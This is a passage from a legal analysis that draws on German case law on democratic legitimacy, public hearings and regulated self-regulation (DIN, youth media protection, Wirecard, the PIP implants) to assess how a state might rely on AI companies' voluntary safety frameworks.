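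The Bundesverfassungsgericht disagreed. It held that, outside the ministries and municipalities, the democracy principle allows bodies whose members lack an unbroken chain of appointment. Parliament may create them by statute to give the people affected a real say, draw on expertise from outside the administration and balance interests fairly. The judges thought this strengthens democracy, because self-government and elections both rest on the idea that people should rule themselves.

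They attached conditions, however. The people as a whole must keep decisive influence, so a statute must sufficiently define the body's tasks and powers in advance, and officials with full democratic legitimacy must supervise it. According to Becker, parliament must also organise the body so that all the interests in it have a chance of being adequately considered. The employees' seats were allowed because the employees were in a minority and the members' assemblies, where they had no seats, still made the basic decisions.

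Becker thinks the court weakened the principle. If the state wanted to use the employees' knowledge, it could have set up channels for information instead of giving them votes. He also does not see why their votes cover every subject on the agenda and not just working conditions. These are good objections to employee votes, but they are weaker against the court's broader point that towns and companies along a river may manage its water together.

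The Federal Joint Committee (*Gemeinsamer Bundesausschuss*) has much more power over outsiders, because it decides which treatments Germany's statutory health insurance pays for. Doctors, hospitals and insurers appoint ten of its members and agree on three impartial ones. Patients' representatives can join the discussion but not vote.

A woman with a chronic, painful bladder disease asked her insurer to pay for a medical device. The insurer refused because the committee had not put the device on its list. After losing in the social courts, she argued that the committee lacked democratic legitimacy because its members were not appointed through a chain leading back to parliament and no minister could instruct them.

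On 10 November 2015 the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2015) dismissed her complaint as inadmissible (1 BvR 2056/12). She had not shown in time that the device had a reasonable prospect of helping her. She had also challenged the committee as an institution without examining the provision that let it decide on medical devices. But the judges called such general doubts about the committee "quite weighty" and explained what a better complaint would have to examine.

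The judges thought the committee might have enough legitimacy to issue a directive that only slightly affects people who helped to make it, but might lack it for one that deeply affects third parties who had no part in making it. The decisive factor is how closely the statute guides the committee. Since the complaint failed on other grounds, these remarks carry less authority than the rulings of 1977 and 2002.

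The health ministry took doubts about the committee's legitimacy seriously enough to commission legal opinions. One of them, *Verfassungsrechtliche Legitimation des Gemeinsamen Bundesausschusses* (Kluth 2017), runs to 255 pages. In another, Kingreen argues that the problem is the directives' binding effect on everyone, not the directives themselves. He would therefore change how they become generally binding and leave the committee's structure and procedures alone. The Federal Social Court has found the committee sufficiently legitimate.

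Kingreen's distinction also clears up much of the confusion about safety frameworks. A company needs no permission to write one, but democratic legitimacy becomes an issue when the state gives the text legal effect for others.

### Standards without public power

Private associations write most of Germany's technical rules. Voelzkow (1996), in *Private Regierungen in der Techniksteuerung*, counted more than 150 organisations that do this, including DIN. They exercise no public power, so they don't have to pass the legitimacy test, but the state has an interest in how they work because authorities and courts rely on their standards.

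In June 1975 the Federal Republic signed a contract with DIN that recognised it as the national standards body. In return, DIN promised to take the public interest into account and to write standards that legislators and authorities can use. The government may send representatives to the bodies that steer DIN's committees, and DIN gives priority to the government's requests for standards. The government doesn't have to approve each standard. The state thus gained influence over the procedure without taking responsibility for the technical details.

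Voelzkow quotes the international definition of a standard as a public document that all interested groups have helped to write and that has their consensus or general approval. Under DIN's rules, manufacturers, users, authorities, consumers and scientists should have a fair share of the seats on committees. A committee publishes its draft, and anyone may object. The committee must then discuss the objections with those who raised them. Consensus means that no important group maintains a serious objection, so a whole industry can probably block a standard, though a single member can't.

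Critics say that industry dominates this process anyway. Companies pay their engineers to attend meetings and profit from a standard that suits their products. Consumers would gain from a stricter standard, but each would gain so little that hardly anyone will spend years on a committee for it. Voelzkow discusses these gaps in participation and the state's attempts to close them at length. A formal right to a seat is evidently not enough for groups that can't afford to use it, so the state has supported a consumer council and an environmental office at DIN and has helped those responsible for workplace safety to take part.

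Voelzkow also raises the possibility that a private system might work worse once the state has made it more democratic. When more groups are involved, more people can delay a decision. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) notes that the European bodies that write technical standards for the AI Act have repeatedly missed their deadlines. A DIN committee could hardly have kept up with Anthropic's revisions of its safety policy.

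That is a reason to choose a committee's topics carefully. It could agree on how to document a test, or on the minimum protection for a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes the model work and that a thief would most likely target. Those questions change more slowly than the tests themselves.

### Does only the parliamentary chain count?

Scholars have argued for decades about whether a body like a medical chamber has democratic legitimacy of its own or only what it derives from parliament.

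The strict view comes mainly from Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde, a constitutional scholar who later became a judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. He developed the chain model in a 1974 study of how judges are selected, and the court built on it in 1990 when it ruled on voting rights for foreigners. Brandl-Michel calls this view monistic because it recognises a single source of legitimacy, the people as a whole. Under this view, a ministry whose head answers to parliament is the normal case, and any other arrangement needs a special justification.

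Equality is the best argument for this view. Each citizen has one equal vote for parliament, but a doctor who also votes for the medical chamber has more influence on health care than a patient does. Becker accepts that members of a self-governing body may live under their own rules as long as they respect outsiders' rights, but he insists that they are not "the people" in the sense of the Basic Law, however sensible their decisions.

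Pluralists also recognize other sources of legitimacy, such as a fair procedure, competent participants and good results. Some of them ground democracy in human dignity, which suggests that anyone subject to power should have a share in it, including people without German citizenship. They can also point out that the chain of appointments sometimes gives voters little real control. A voter has almost no influence on an official five appointments removed, who may know less about the subject than the people she regulates.

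Results and expertise are weaker sources than participation, though. Somebody has to decide what counts as a good result, and a catastrophe would show that the rules had failed only after the harm was done. Experts can estimate how likely a model is to help a terrorist, but that knowledge doesn't entitle them to accept the risk on behalf of others, because deciding when a risk becomes unacceptable is a value judgement, as Marburger said of nuclear plants.

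The court has taken a position between the camps. Since 2002 it has given participation some weight, but it still requires a statute and state supervision. Brandl-Michel thinks the dispute has largely died down and that most scholars now accept some alternative forms, although they still disagree on the basics.

The two sides differ less over frontier AI than they appear to. Functional self-government works because the group's members can be identified. A medical chamber serves doctors, and a water association serves the towns and companies along its river. But a biological weapon made with the help of an AI model could kill anyone, so a body that gave everyone affected a say would look very much like parliament. Even a committed pluralist therefore has little reason to let AI developers, or developers and a few invited experts, decide how much of this danger is acceptable.

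### A framework written by one company

A voluntary safety framework involves no public power, so neither camp can call it unconstitutional for lacking a democratic mandate. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* instead applies a standard from political theory. Rost rated six arrangements on six criteria as "strong", "adequate", "strained" or "failing". The voluntary commitments of frontier AI companies, including the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, failed on four criteria, more than any other arrangement.

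| Arrangement | Legitimacy |
|---|---|
| American regulation of AI medical devices | Adequate |
| International nuclear safeguards | Adequate |
| Algorithms in American sentencing | Strained |
| EU AI Act | Strained |
| UK AI Security Institute | Strained |
| Voluntary company commitments | Failing |

Rost gives the last rating because no democratic body authorised the commitments, and because the companies define the risks, choose the criteria and interpret their own results. Rost rates the AI Act higher because an elected parliament took part in passing it, but marks it down partly because standards bodies without comparable authority turn its goals into technical specifications. This objection to standards bodies resembles the German worry about DIN.

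Rost acknowledges that the ratings are one person's judgement, and the same person devised the criteria. This rating in particular is difficult because it depends on whether an arrangement offers public justifications that those subject to its decisions could reasonably accept. Companies do offer some, such as Anthropic's long explanation of why it gave up its commitment to pause. It's also unclear who is "subject" to a safety framework, since the company has to follow it but other people face the danger.

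"Failing" seems a little severe if judged by that question alone. But Rost's reasons mostly concern who authorised the companies to decide. The finding is hard to dispute on that point, though it has little legal significance as long as the framework is voluntary.

This changes if the state gives the framework legal effect. Suppose a statute let developers release a model if they followed Anthropic's safety policy in its current version. A smaller developer would then be like the small builder, bound in practice by a text that a bigger competitor wrote. The public would be like the woman with the bladder disease, except that it would not even have a representative in the discussion.

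Such a statute would fare badly under each precedent. In 1972 the court would not let legislatures give up their influence on the content of rules, and this statute would give up nearly all of it. In 1977 two sides with opposing interests had bargained over a fixed text before a minister examined it, whereas Anthropic would write the text alone and could change it afterwards. The water associations at least had towns and companies with different interests in their assemblies. According to the 2015 remarks, legitimacy may be missing when a rule deeply affects outsiders who had no part in making it and the statute gives little guidance, which is almost exactly the case here.

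Anthropic's board has to consult the financially independent Long-Term Benefit Trust on every new version of its safety framework, which is a real check on the profit motive and more than most companies offer. But neither voters nor the people at risk have any influence on who sits on the Trust. Outside reviewers such as METR add expertise, but they don't represent anyone, and they would lose some of their value as reviewers if they tried to.

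A pluralist would also consider results, but a single good decision, such as OpenAI's choice not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, is weak support for having power over everyone else.

### What a legislature would have to add

These demands are addressed to the legislature and the authorities, and nearly all of them apply only if the state relies on a company's framework. They do not oblige the company to appoint outsiders to its board or hold a public consultation before it revises the framework.

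| Demand | If the framework is voluntary | If the law relies on the text |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders help to write it | Good practice, which nobody owes | The legislature should provide for it, by analogy with the 2002 decision |
| A statute guides its content | Not owed for the framework, though the duty to protect may require legislation anyway | Owed by the legislature, by analogy with the decisions of 1972 and 2015 |
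| A public authority adopts it | Not owed | Owed before the text affects others, by analogy with the 1977 decision |

The case law doesn't prescribe how many seats each group should have. A sensible drafting group would include several developers, so that no single developer could tailor the rules to its own product, along with specialists in public health and computer security and people with no commercial interest in the outcome. The EU went partway towards this when it had independent experts draft its Code of Practice, although Rost cites criticism that industry had better access than civil society. Given Voelzkow's evidence on DIN, the state should also be ready to pay for the time of groups that can't afford to attend.

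The right balance of members depends on what the group may do. If it only drafts rules, developers could even hold a majority, because a public authority still has to examine the draft. If its vote were final, the group would exercise public power, and members with democratic legitimacy would need to control the decision, as the rule of double majority requires for state bodies. The exception would be a self-governing body created by parliament on the 2002 model, but that model suits a group running its own affairs, and the risk of a pandemic extends well beyond the AI industry.

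How detailed the statute must be depends on who bears the consequences of the rule. A rule on how developers format their test reports affects mainly the developers, so a short authorisation might be enough. A capability threshold for biological weapons affects everyone, so parliament should define the harm and set the level of protection itself, as the analogy with Kalkar also suggests.

Adoption gives the drafters' rules legitimacy only if the official can decide whether to adopt them. The minister in the 1977 case could only accept or refuse the text, which was tolerable because unions and employers had negotiated it with opposing interests. Developers all benefit from weaker duties, even if they compete on everything else, so an authority that adopts their text should also be able to demand stricter terms. This last requirement is an inference from the 1977 decision and goes further than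 it.

The objection that this process would be too slow for AI applies only to changes that loosen the adopted rules, such as less frequent testing, because only those have to wait for the authority. The law sets a minimum, so a company can exceed the rules the same day.

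## What procedure and remedies are owed

Even an authority that answers to parliament can approve a dangerous change if nobody who knew about the danger had a chance to speak. German law therefore gives some people a say before a decision and access to a court afterwards. The state owes people these protections far more often than a private company does.

### What neighbours gained at Mülheim-Kärlich

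West Germany's licensing procedure for nuclear plants included a public hearing. According to Danzmann's *The Challenge of Public Hearings as Experienced in the FRG*, the authority had to announce a project in its official gazette and a local daily newspaper as soon as the documents were complete.

In the Mülheim-Kärlich case of 1979 (BVerfGE 53, 30), a woman who lived in the area of a plant near Koblenz complained that the authority had left the public out when the plans changed. According to Wolf, in *Das Bundesverfassungsgericht*, the question was whether leaving people out could violate their rights, whatever the authority finally decided.

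Until then the administrative courts had mostly held that officials did not violate neighbours' own rights by leaving them out of the procedure, because neighbours took part to help officials learn the facts. According to the University of Texas School of Law's translation of the Kalkar case, the farmer complained that the licensing had not followed certain procedures. The local court likewise did not accept that this invaded his rights to life and personality.

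The Federal Constitutional Court took a different view in 1979. It held that the state has a duty to protect people's lives from nuclear accidents, and that it fulfils part of this duty through rules that require an authority to hear the public before it issues a licence. An authority that disregards such a rule may therefore violate the basic rights of the people the rule protects. This applies only to procedural rules that the state made to protect those people, but the court included the rules on public participation in nuclear licensing.

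The idea owed much to the constitutional scholar Peter Häberle, who argued that a procedure open to all relevant interests can do more for basic rights than a later lawsuit. A court may not rule on a reactor until after the operator has built it.

The woman still lost. Her case came from interim proceedings, in which a court weighs whether work may continue until the final judgment, and the majority let the lower court's assessment stand. Wolf finds this hard to reconcile with the rights the court had just announced. Judges Helmut Simon and Hermann Heußner dissented. They thought vague safety standards were easier to accept if a formal procedure, which courts could check, ensured that the authority examined the essential points. Their argument suits frontier AI because when a statute leaves the details open, the public has little to rely on besides procedure.

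Opponents had more success in 1988, when the Federal Administrative Court overturned the plant's first permit. The plant had entered service about a year earlier, and it never ran again after the ruling.

Badura explains that a neighbour can ask a court to annul a permit or order additional protective conditions, and must base either claim on a substantive right. The courts do not redo the safety assessment. In a pleading against the Biblis nuclear plant, the lawyer Wiltrud Rülle-Hengesbach concedes that the Federal Administrative Court left much of that judgement to the authorities in 1989 and again in 1998. The European Court of Human Rights examines both the substance of an environmental decision and the procedure behind it, but in a case about a German nuclear waste repository it also gave the state wide discretion over the substance, according to the Global Health and Human Rights Database's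 *Traube v. Germany*.

Wolf also doubts that hearings achieve much. Officials and applicants often settle the important points informally beforehand, and objectors then argue about a nearly finished decision. He quotes Hoffmann-Riem's warning that people are more likely to bypass formal rules they find burdensome and unnecessary. An AI regulator that talks to a handful of companies every week would be especially prone to bypassing them.

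### When a private company owes a hearing

A private company can usually choose its customers without giving those it turns away a hearing. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 11 April 2018* (2018) confirmed that private parties have no general duty to treat people equally, but made an exception in a case about a football supporter.

In 2006, a sixteen-year-old Bayern Munich supporter followed the club to a match in Duisburg. Supporters of the two clubs clashed afterwards, and the police detained about 50 people to establish their identities. Prosecutors began to investigate him for rioting. The Duisburg club then banned him from every stadium in Germany until June 2008, which it could do because the professional clubs had authorised one another to impose such bans. Prosecutors dropped the case, but the Duisburg club kept the ban without hearing him. Bayern Munich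 expelled him and cancelled his annual pass.

Basic rights do not bind a football club directly, but civil courts must take them into account when they interpret private law. German lawyers call this indirect horizontal effect (*mittelbare Drittwirkung*). The judges reasoned that a club that opens its matches to everyone takes on a special responsibility. It may not exclude someone without a factual reason if the exclusion considerably affects their ability to take part in social life.

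Because the club must have a reason for a ban, it also has procedural duties. It must make a reasonable effort to find out what happened and must normally hear the person before banning him. If he asks, it must give its reasons so that he can go to court. A well-founded fear of future trouble is enough for a ban, so the club does not have to prove a crime. In justified cases, it can impose the ban first and hear the person later.

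The supporter lost because he had knowingly associated with a violent group and had been able to answer the allegations in the civil courts. The last of those courts ruled more than a year after the ban had ended, so the court proceedings were a poor substitute for a hearing. The German football association's guidelines now generally provide for a hearing before a ban.

In July 2021 the Federal Court of Justice applied similar reasoning to Facebook (III ZR 179/20 and III ZR 192/20), which had deleted two users' posts as hate speech and temporarily restricted their accounts. The court accepted that Facebook may set stricter standards than the criminal law. But it weighed Facebook's freedom to run its business against its users' freedom of expression, and found the terms invalid because they did not guarantee a fair procedure. Facebook had to restore the posts.

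| | Stadium ban | Deleted post | Blocked account |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Notice** | Normally before the ban, as part of the hearing | Promptly after deletion | Before the block |
| **Reasons** | On request | With the notice | With the notice |
| **Hearing** | Normally before, later in justified cases | Afterwards | Normally before |
| **Fresh decision** | Not required separately | Required, and the post may go back up | Required after the user has replied |

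Scholars disagree about how far the stadium decision reaches. Matthias Ruffert regards it as a correct ruling on one unusual case. Michael Grünberger, in Verfassungsblog's *Warum der Stadionverbots-Beschluss weit mehr ist als nur Common Sense* (2018), doubts that the court would have spent more than eight years on a case that common sense could settle. The Facebook rulings give Grünberger some support, because the Federal Court of Justice found the approach useful in cases unrelated to stadiums, though it refused to treat Facebook like the state.

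### From bans to safety decisions

If an AI company's software suspends a biologist's account because her questions look like preparations for a weapon, her position resembles the banned supporter's. The company offers its service to everyone, singles her out on suspicion, and may cut her off from something she depends on for work. A German court could well require the company to give her reasons and a hearing, though it would probably let the company suspend the account first. This inference rests on analogy and is weaker if she can easily switch to a competitor.

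The stadium case was about unequal treatment, whereas a company's decision to weaken a safeguard excludes nobody and treats everyone alike. The supporter also knew facts about himself that the club needed to hear, but nobody can say which of the people who might die in an epidemic has comparable information about a classifier.

The analogy still has some support. The Federal Constitutional Court explained that private parties need no such procedure where a decision clearly does not conflict with others' protected rights, but a weaker safeguard might endanger people's lives, a more serious interest than watching football. The court also named an imbalance of power between the parties as a factor that can strengthen the effect of basic rights in private law.

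But the court derived the hearing from the club's duty to justify an exclusion, and no court has derived a similar duty towards the whole public from the right to life. A judge who did so for AI would struggle to explain why a carmaker or a chemical company need not consult the public before every change to a product. If the public is to have a say in safety decisions, parliament will have to provide for it.

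### Who could claim what

Engel recommends breaking up problems of private rule-making by asking "who asks whom for what?". For safety frameworks the answers differ widely.

A member of the public who fears a catastrophe could ask a civil court to order the company to stop endangering her. She would need to show a concrete threat to her own life or health, and the company would reply that only an unknown criminal could cause the catastrophe. If an authority had approved the company's safeguards, she could challenge the approval in an administrative court. She must show that the authority may have violated one of her own rights. A statute gives her such a right only if it is meant to protect individuals as well as the general public.

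The farmer in the Kalkar case had land near the reactor, but a claimant challenging the oversight of an AI model can't rely on physical proximity. If everyone is equally at risk, a court may suspect that the claimant is suing on behalf of the public, which German law generally does not allow. The Federal Constitutional Court's 2021 climate order helps the claimant, because the court held that a person can be individually affected even if very many others are too. However, that case was a constitutional complaint, and the wording of the statute would matter more in an administrative court.

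Nuclear law also shows that neighbours can have a claim even when the danger comes from a criminal attack. In 2013 a court in Schleswig overturned the permit for a nuclear waste store at Brunsbüttel after a neighbour sued. It found that the authority had not properly examined the risk of attacks with an airliner or anti-tank weapons. When the government later proposed to amend the Atomic Energy Act, the lawyer Ulrich Wollenteit told parliament that the draft called this hard-won protection into question. A legislature can therefore widen or narrow access to the courts. For AI, it could state that the safety rules protect individuals, or let recognised associations sue, as environmental associations already can.

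**Users and customers.** A customer has a contract, which makes suing easier but limits what she can demand. She can challenge unfair terms or the loss of her account, but she normally can't make the company follow its safety framework unless the contract includes it. A hospital buying access for its staff could negotiate such a clause. If a company falsely advertised that it followed its framework, competitors and consumer associations might be able to stop the advertising under unfair competition law, but that would not make the company follow the framework.

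Germany's Whistleblower Protection Act of 2023 protects employees who report certain violations of law to an internal office or an official external one. If the employer then dismisses them, it must prove that the report was not the reason. Breaking a voluntary framework does not in itself violate the law, so a report about it may fall outside the Act. A private evaluator such as METR is also not an official reporting office, so the Act would do little for someone dismissed over dealings with METR, as Korbak says he was at OpenAI.

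The Trade Secrets Act of 2019 is more generous in that it permits disclosing a secret to expose "other misconduct" as well as illegal acts, if the disclosure is suited to protecting the public interest. A German employee could also challenge the dismissal in a labour court, usually within three weeks. If the workplace has a works council and the employer did not consult it first, the dismissal is void.

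The company facing a regulator has the strongest position of any party. An authority that wants to prohibit a release must normally hear the company first and give written reasons. The company can then challenge the order in court, which generally suspends it unless the authority has reason to enforce it at once. All this is settled administrative law. It is uncomfortable that the people in danger have to fight for a hearing that the company gets automatically.

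### A safeguard weakened a month before release

A company plans to release a model on 1 June. Its framework promises that a classifier will check every answer about dangerous biology before the user sees it. In late April, engineers find that the classifier slows the model down and blocks answers to many harmless questions from students. The company now wants to check answers after sending them, and to suspend users who misuse the model.

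If the framework is voluntary, German law gives the public no procedure, and the company can rewrite the promise. But if a statute relies on the framework and an authority has approved this safeguard, the statute could require the following steps.

*Publication.* On 1 May the company sends the authority the new wording and its test results, and the authority publishes the proposal. People need to be able to read a rule in order to object to it, an issue also raised in the dispute over public access to European standards. The statute would have to define which changes trigger the procedure. Nuclear law uses the term "essential modification". *The concept of essential modification within the meaning of Sect. 7* (1981) concerns a man who challenged several partial licences and a later decision modifying them, partly because the authority had not involved the public. The courts refused to suspend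 the licences while his case was pending. A clearer test for AI would cover any change that is likely to increase the number of dangerous answers reaching users.

The company has to give its reasons for the change and explain what the change will do. Suppose that in tests the old system gave harmful answers to 2 in 1,000 dangerous requests, and the new one to 10 in 1,000. If users make 5,000 such requests a month, the expected number of harmful answers rises from 10 to 50 a month. The company may have a good reason to accept this increase, but it has to give the figures.

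Outsiders have until 15 May to comment. A biologist might point out that suspending a user does not help once he has copied the instructions. A teacher might confirm that the old classifier is useless in class. The company would owe the public this opportunity only because the statute required it. By analogy with Mülheim-Kärlich, however, an authority that skipped this step could violate the basic rights of the people the step was meant to protect.

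An official who did not negotiate the change with the company decides by 25 May. She must address the main objections and may impose conditions. She might keep the advance check for questions about pathogens and drop it for the rest of biology, which would satisfy the teacher and most of the engineers. The independence requirement goes further than current law, which excludes officials with a personal interest in a case but not those who have worked on it.

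*Review.* If she refuses, the company can sue, and it can meanwhile release the model on 1 June with the old safeguard. If she approves, the biologist can sue only if the statute gives him a right of his own. He would also have to ask the court to suspend the approval immediately, because a judgment two years later would come too late. The woman at Mülheim-Kärlich lost at this stage. If anyone can download a model's weights, the interim ruling is in effect final, because nobody can recall the copies. A court should therefore give irreversible harm much more weight than a few weeks of lost sales.

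### Delay, trade secrets and dangerous details

In the example, the procedure delays the weaker safeguard but not the model. The delay is harder to justify in a real emergency. If the classifier stopped doctors from getting advice on a poisoning, for example, waiting until 25 May would be absurd. German administrative law already lets an authority act without a hearing when there is imminent danger, and the authority could allow a temporary change and take comments afterwards. The exception needs an expiry date, or companies would call mere inconveniences emergencies.

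A company also has a legitimate interest in keeping its methods from competitors. Under Germany's Federal Immission Control Act, which governs the licensing of factories, applicants mark their trade secrets and submit them separately. They must also publish a description of the content, detailed enough for people to judge whether the plant could affect them, as far as this is possible without revealing the secrets. An AI company could likewise publish how often its safeguard fails without revealing how the classifier works.

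If an authority refuses to show a file to the court hearing a case, a special panel of judges can read the file behind closed doors and decide whether the refusal is lawful. The Federal Constitutional Court demanded such a review in 1999 because otherwise nobody could check the authority's claim that a file had to stay secret. If the panel upholds the refusal, the court hearing the case must decide without the file, and a claimant might lose because the best evidence is secret. For AI, parliament could let the court hearing the case read the file itself, though the claimant would have to trust judges who had seen evidence that she had not.

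In civil cases, courts can classify trade secrets as confidential and limit access to a few named people. These limits would suit a dispute between a company and a business customer better than one in which thousands of people want to know whether they are safe.

Some details, such as a set of questions that reliably gets past a classifier, are too dangerous to publish even if they have no commercial value. The authority could show them to vetted specialists and give everyone else a summary of the weakness. The Brunsbüttel case suggests that this can work. Much about the feared attacks stayed secret, but the court could still find that the authority had not examined them properly.

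## Supervising private enforcers and auditors

Vetted specialists can examine evidence that is too dangerous to publish, but somebody has to check the specialists. Germany has dealt with this problem for decades, because private bodies help enforce its rules on youth protection, company accounts and medical devices.

Usually, a public authority recognises a private body if it meets conditions such as independence and expertise. The authority then defers to the body's decisions within certain limits, which gives companies a reason to submit to the body. The authority supervises the body and can withdraw recognition and enforce the rules itself if the body does poor work. Without that last power, the state could hardly meet its fallback responsibility.

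### How youth media protection works

Germany's states regulate youth protection in private broadcasting and online media through a 2003 treaty, the *Jugendmedienschutz-Staatsvertrag*. The latest version, reproduced in TLM's *JMStV* (2025), took effect on 1 December 2025. The regulator, the Commission for the Protection of Minors in the Media (KJM), decides on behalf of all fourteen state media authorities. KJM's activity report, *11. Tätigkeitsbericht* (2025), calls the system "regulated self-regulation" and lists the four private bodies the commission has recognised. The FSF checks television and the FSM online services, while the FSK and the USK deal with films and games online.

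Gesetze Bayern's *§ 19 Einrichtungen der Freiwilligen Selbstkontrolle* sets six conditions for recognising a self-regulation body. Its examiners must be independent and competent, and some must come from groups that work on youth protection. Many providers must fund it. It needs guidelines that are likely to protect children effectively, and rules of procedure that cover sanctions and let youth welfare organisations ask for a decision to be reviewed. It must hear a provider before deciding and give written reasons, and it must have a complaints office. Anyone who deliberately gives false information to obtain recognition risks a fine of up to €500,000.

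The condition on funding prevents a body from depending on a single company. The Bundestag's lobby register (2026) lists about 40 large online companies as members of the FSM, so the FSM would continue to operate if one of them left in protest at a decision.

Suppose a television station wants to show a violent crime film at 8 p.m. and the FSF approves the slot. The KJM can't act against the station just because it would have preferred 10 p.m. It may intervene only if the FSF exceeded the legal limits of its margin of judgement (*Beurteilungsspielraum*). A debatable opinion about what frightens twelve-year-olds is within those limits. Under general German administrative law, an examiner exceeds them by, for example, getting the facts wrong, misreading the law or relying on irrelevant considerations.

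Online providers have similar protection. If the monitoring office jugendschutz.net finds a possible violation by an FSM member, it tells the FSM first. The FSM then has one week to open proceedings, and if it doesn't, jugendschutz.net informs the KJM. Providers that belong to no recognised body deal with the regulator directly, and the KJM must point out the advantages of membership when it accuses them of a violation.

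However, the KJM owes the private bodies no deference on content that the treaty bans outright, such as Holocaust denial or child pornography. The states left the private bodies the final say, within limits, only on matters where reasonable people disagree.

The KJM can also correct a body's mistakes without withdrawing its recognition. Gesetze Bayern's *§ 19b Aufsicht über Einrichtungen der Freiwilligen Selbstkontrolle* allows it to object to a decision outside the margin and demand that the body reverse it. It can also order a body to carry out its duties. If a body has wrongly approved an age check or a filter, the KJM has three months to declare the approval void or impose conditions on the provider. In more serious cases, it can attach conditions to the body's recognition, or withdraw it in whole or in part, without paying compensation.

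Courts might review the regulator more strictly than the regulator is allowed to review the private bodies. *Zum Beurteilungsspielraum der KJM bei der Bewertung von Jugendmedienschutzfragen (2010)* argued that it was still unsettled whether the KJM has its own margin of judgement.

### Has it worked?

The federal and state governments ordered an external evaluation when they introduced the youth media protection system, partly because regulated self-regulation was new to them, according to the Hans-Bredow-Institut's *Analyse des Jugendmedienschutzsystems* (2007). In *Evaluierung des JMStV*, Frank (2008) thought the concept had proved itself but saw a problem with incentives, because online providers were reluctant to join the private self-regulation bodies. Frank proposed letting these bodies approve age-verification systems and youth protection software to make membership more valuable.

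The states took a long time to let the private bodies assess age-verification systems. An earlier version of the treaty, in Gesetze Bayern's *JMStV 19a*, let them assess only youth protection software. The 2025 amendment, printed in the Gesetz- und Verordnungsblatt für das Land Hessen (2025), also lets providers submit age-verification systems to them. The KJM had already assessed more than 100 such systems. It still sets the requirements but now needs the private bodies' agreement.

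That last detail is somewhat suspect, because a regulator that needs the consent of the bodies it supervises can't easily raise the standard if they object. The Hans-Bredow-Institut has warned against careless changes to the system, which it compared to a balanced house of cards.

The KJM's figures are hard to interpret. Between March 2023 and February 2025 it decided seven broadcasting cases and found violations in six, compared with 26 cases in the previous two years. Online cases rose from 99 to 553. The KJM attributes this rise mainly to better cooperation between authorities and better tools, including AI software that searches social media (Etteldorf, 2025, *Youth protection organisations report high numbers of checks and complaints*). Most of the online cases concerned political extremism, often in posts on social networks, personal websites and blogs, and membership of a private body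 does little about individuals who don't want to comply.

The KJM also confirmed all 120 age ratings that the FSF submitted to it in that period. This suggests the two apply similar standards, but the FSF had asked for these confirmations, so the figure does not show how often the KJM overrules a private body.

According to FSM statistics reported in heise online's *Youth Protection 2025*, the association's hotline received 28,598 reports in 2025, and its lawyers found violations in 74 per cent of them. Justified complaints against member companies fell from 4,849 to 430 in a single year, which heise online takes as a sign that voluntary commitments are increasingly effective. They may be, but those companies fund the association that counted their violations. The drop could also have other causes, since the share of reported illegal content on German servers fell in the same year from more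 than half to about 23 per cent.

The states will evaluate the treaty again three years after the new version took effect, but only to see how well the new rules on content warnings and on child protection in operating systems have worked. They have not scheduled a new review of the private bodies.

The Network Enforcement Act of 2017 applied a similar model to illegal posts on large social networks. A platform had to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours and most other illegal posts within seven days, and risked a fine of up to €50 million if it failed to handle complaints properly. It could refer a difficult case to a recognised private body if it agreed to accept the decision. The Federal Office of Justice recognised the FSM as such a body in 2020. KJM's *Achter Bericht* shows that the media regulator had wanted to take part in the recognition process and exchange information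 regularly. This was reasonable, since the FSM would otherwise answer to two authorities that might not talk to each other. The arrangement reveals little about the model because it lasted only a few years and ended when EU law displaced most of the Act in 2024, not because of how it had performed.

### The accounting panel and Wirecard

In 2005 Germany gave a private panel, the *Deutsche Prüfstelle für Rechnungslegung*, first responsibility for examining listed companies' accounts. The justice ministry recognised it by contract. The panel drew random samples, followed up signs of errors and examined companies at the request of the financial regulator, BaFin.

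Companies cooperated voluntarily. If one refused, or rejected the panel's findings, BaFin could examine the accounts itself with official powers. It could also take over if it seriously doubted that the panel had examined the accounts properly or reached the correct result.

The panel's design was good on paper, and in some ways better than the one for youth media. Listed companies paid for the panel through a compulsory levy, so none could stop its funding, and they could not choose a more lenient examiner.

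Wirecard, a payment company near Munich, joined Germany's leading share index in September 2018. In January 2019 the *Financial Times* reported suspected forgery in Wirecard's Singapore office. In February BaFin asked the panel to examine Wirecard's accounts for the first half of 2018. That month it also banned investors from betting on a fall in Wirecard's share price, and it later filed a criminal complaint against journalists from the newspaper and others.

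The panel had about fifteen examiners and an annual budget of roughly €6 million. German newspapers reported that a single employee did most of the work on Wirecard. Sixteen months later the panel still had no result. It had waited for a special audit that Wirecard had commissioned from the accounting firm KPMG. In April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not verify a large part of the company's business. In June Wirecard's regular auditor, EY, refused to approve the latest accounts, and the company admitted that €1.9 billion probably did not exist. It filed for insolvency on 25 June.

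BaFin argued that it could not intervene while the panel was still working. The panel replied that its job was to find accounting errors and it had no power to search offices or seize documents. Both had a point. A private panel that relies on voluntary cooperation can correct an honest company's mistakes but is badly equipped to catch a company that forges bank statements. However, BaFin arguably could have taken over, because the panel had made so little progress that there was good reason to doubt it was conducting the examination properly.

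The European Securities and Markets Authority reviewed the affair in November 2020. It found weaknesses in how the panel conducted its examinations and questioned BaFin's independence from companies and the finance ministry.

The government ended its contract with the panel within days of the insolvency. Its first reform bill still left random checks to a private body, but parliament removed that provision. Since January 2022, BaFin alone has checked company accounts. It can question outsiders such as banks, search premises with a court order and tell the public about an examination early. The 2021 reform also barred companies from keeping the same auditor for more than ten years and raised the limits on auditors' liability.

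Investors who sued the state had little success. Courts in Frankfurt dismissed claims against BaFin, partly because it supervises companies in the public interest and not for individual shareholders. So the state had an effective way to take the task back, but it did not compensate people who lost money because it acted too late.

### The breast implants and the certifier

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Several hundred thousand women worldwide received its implants. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, and the company soon became insolvent.

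Under EU law, a manufacturer needs a certificate from a "notified body" before it can sell such a device. A notified body is a certifier, usually private, that a national authority has approved. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, which assessed PIP's quality system and the design documents for the implants.

TÜV Rheinland made eight announced visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, but never inspected the company's business records or had the implants tested. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed in 2012, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved gel.

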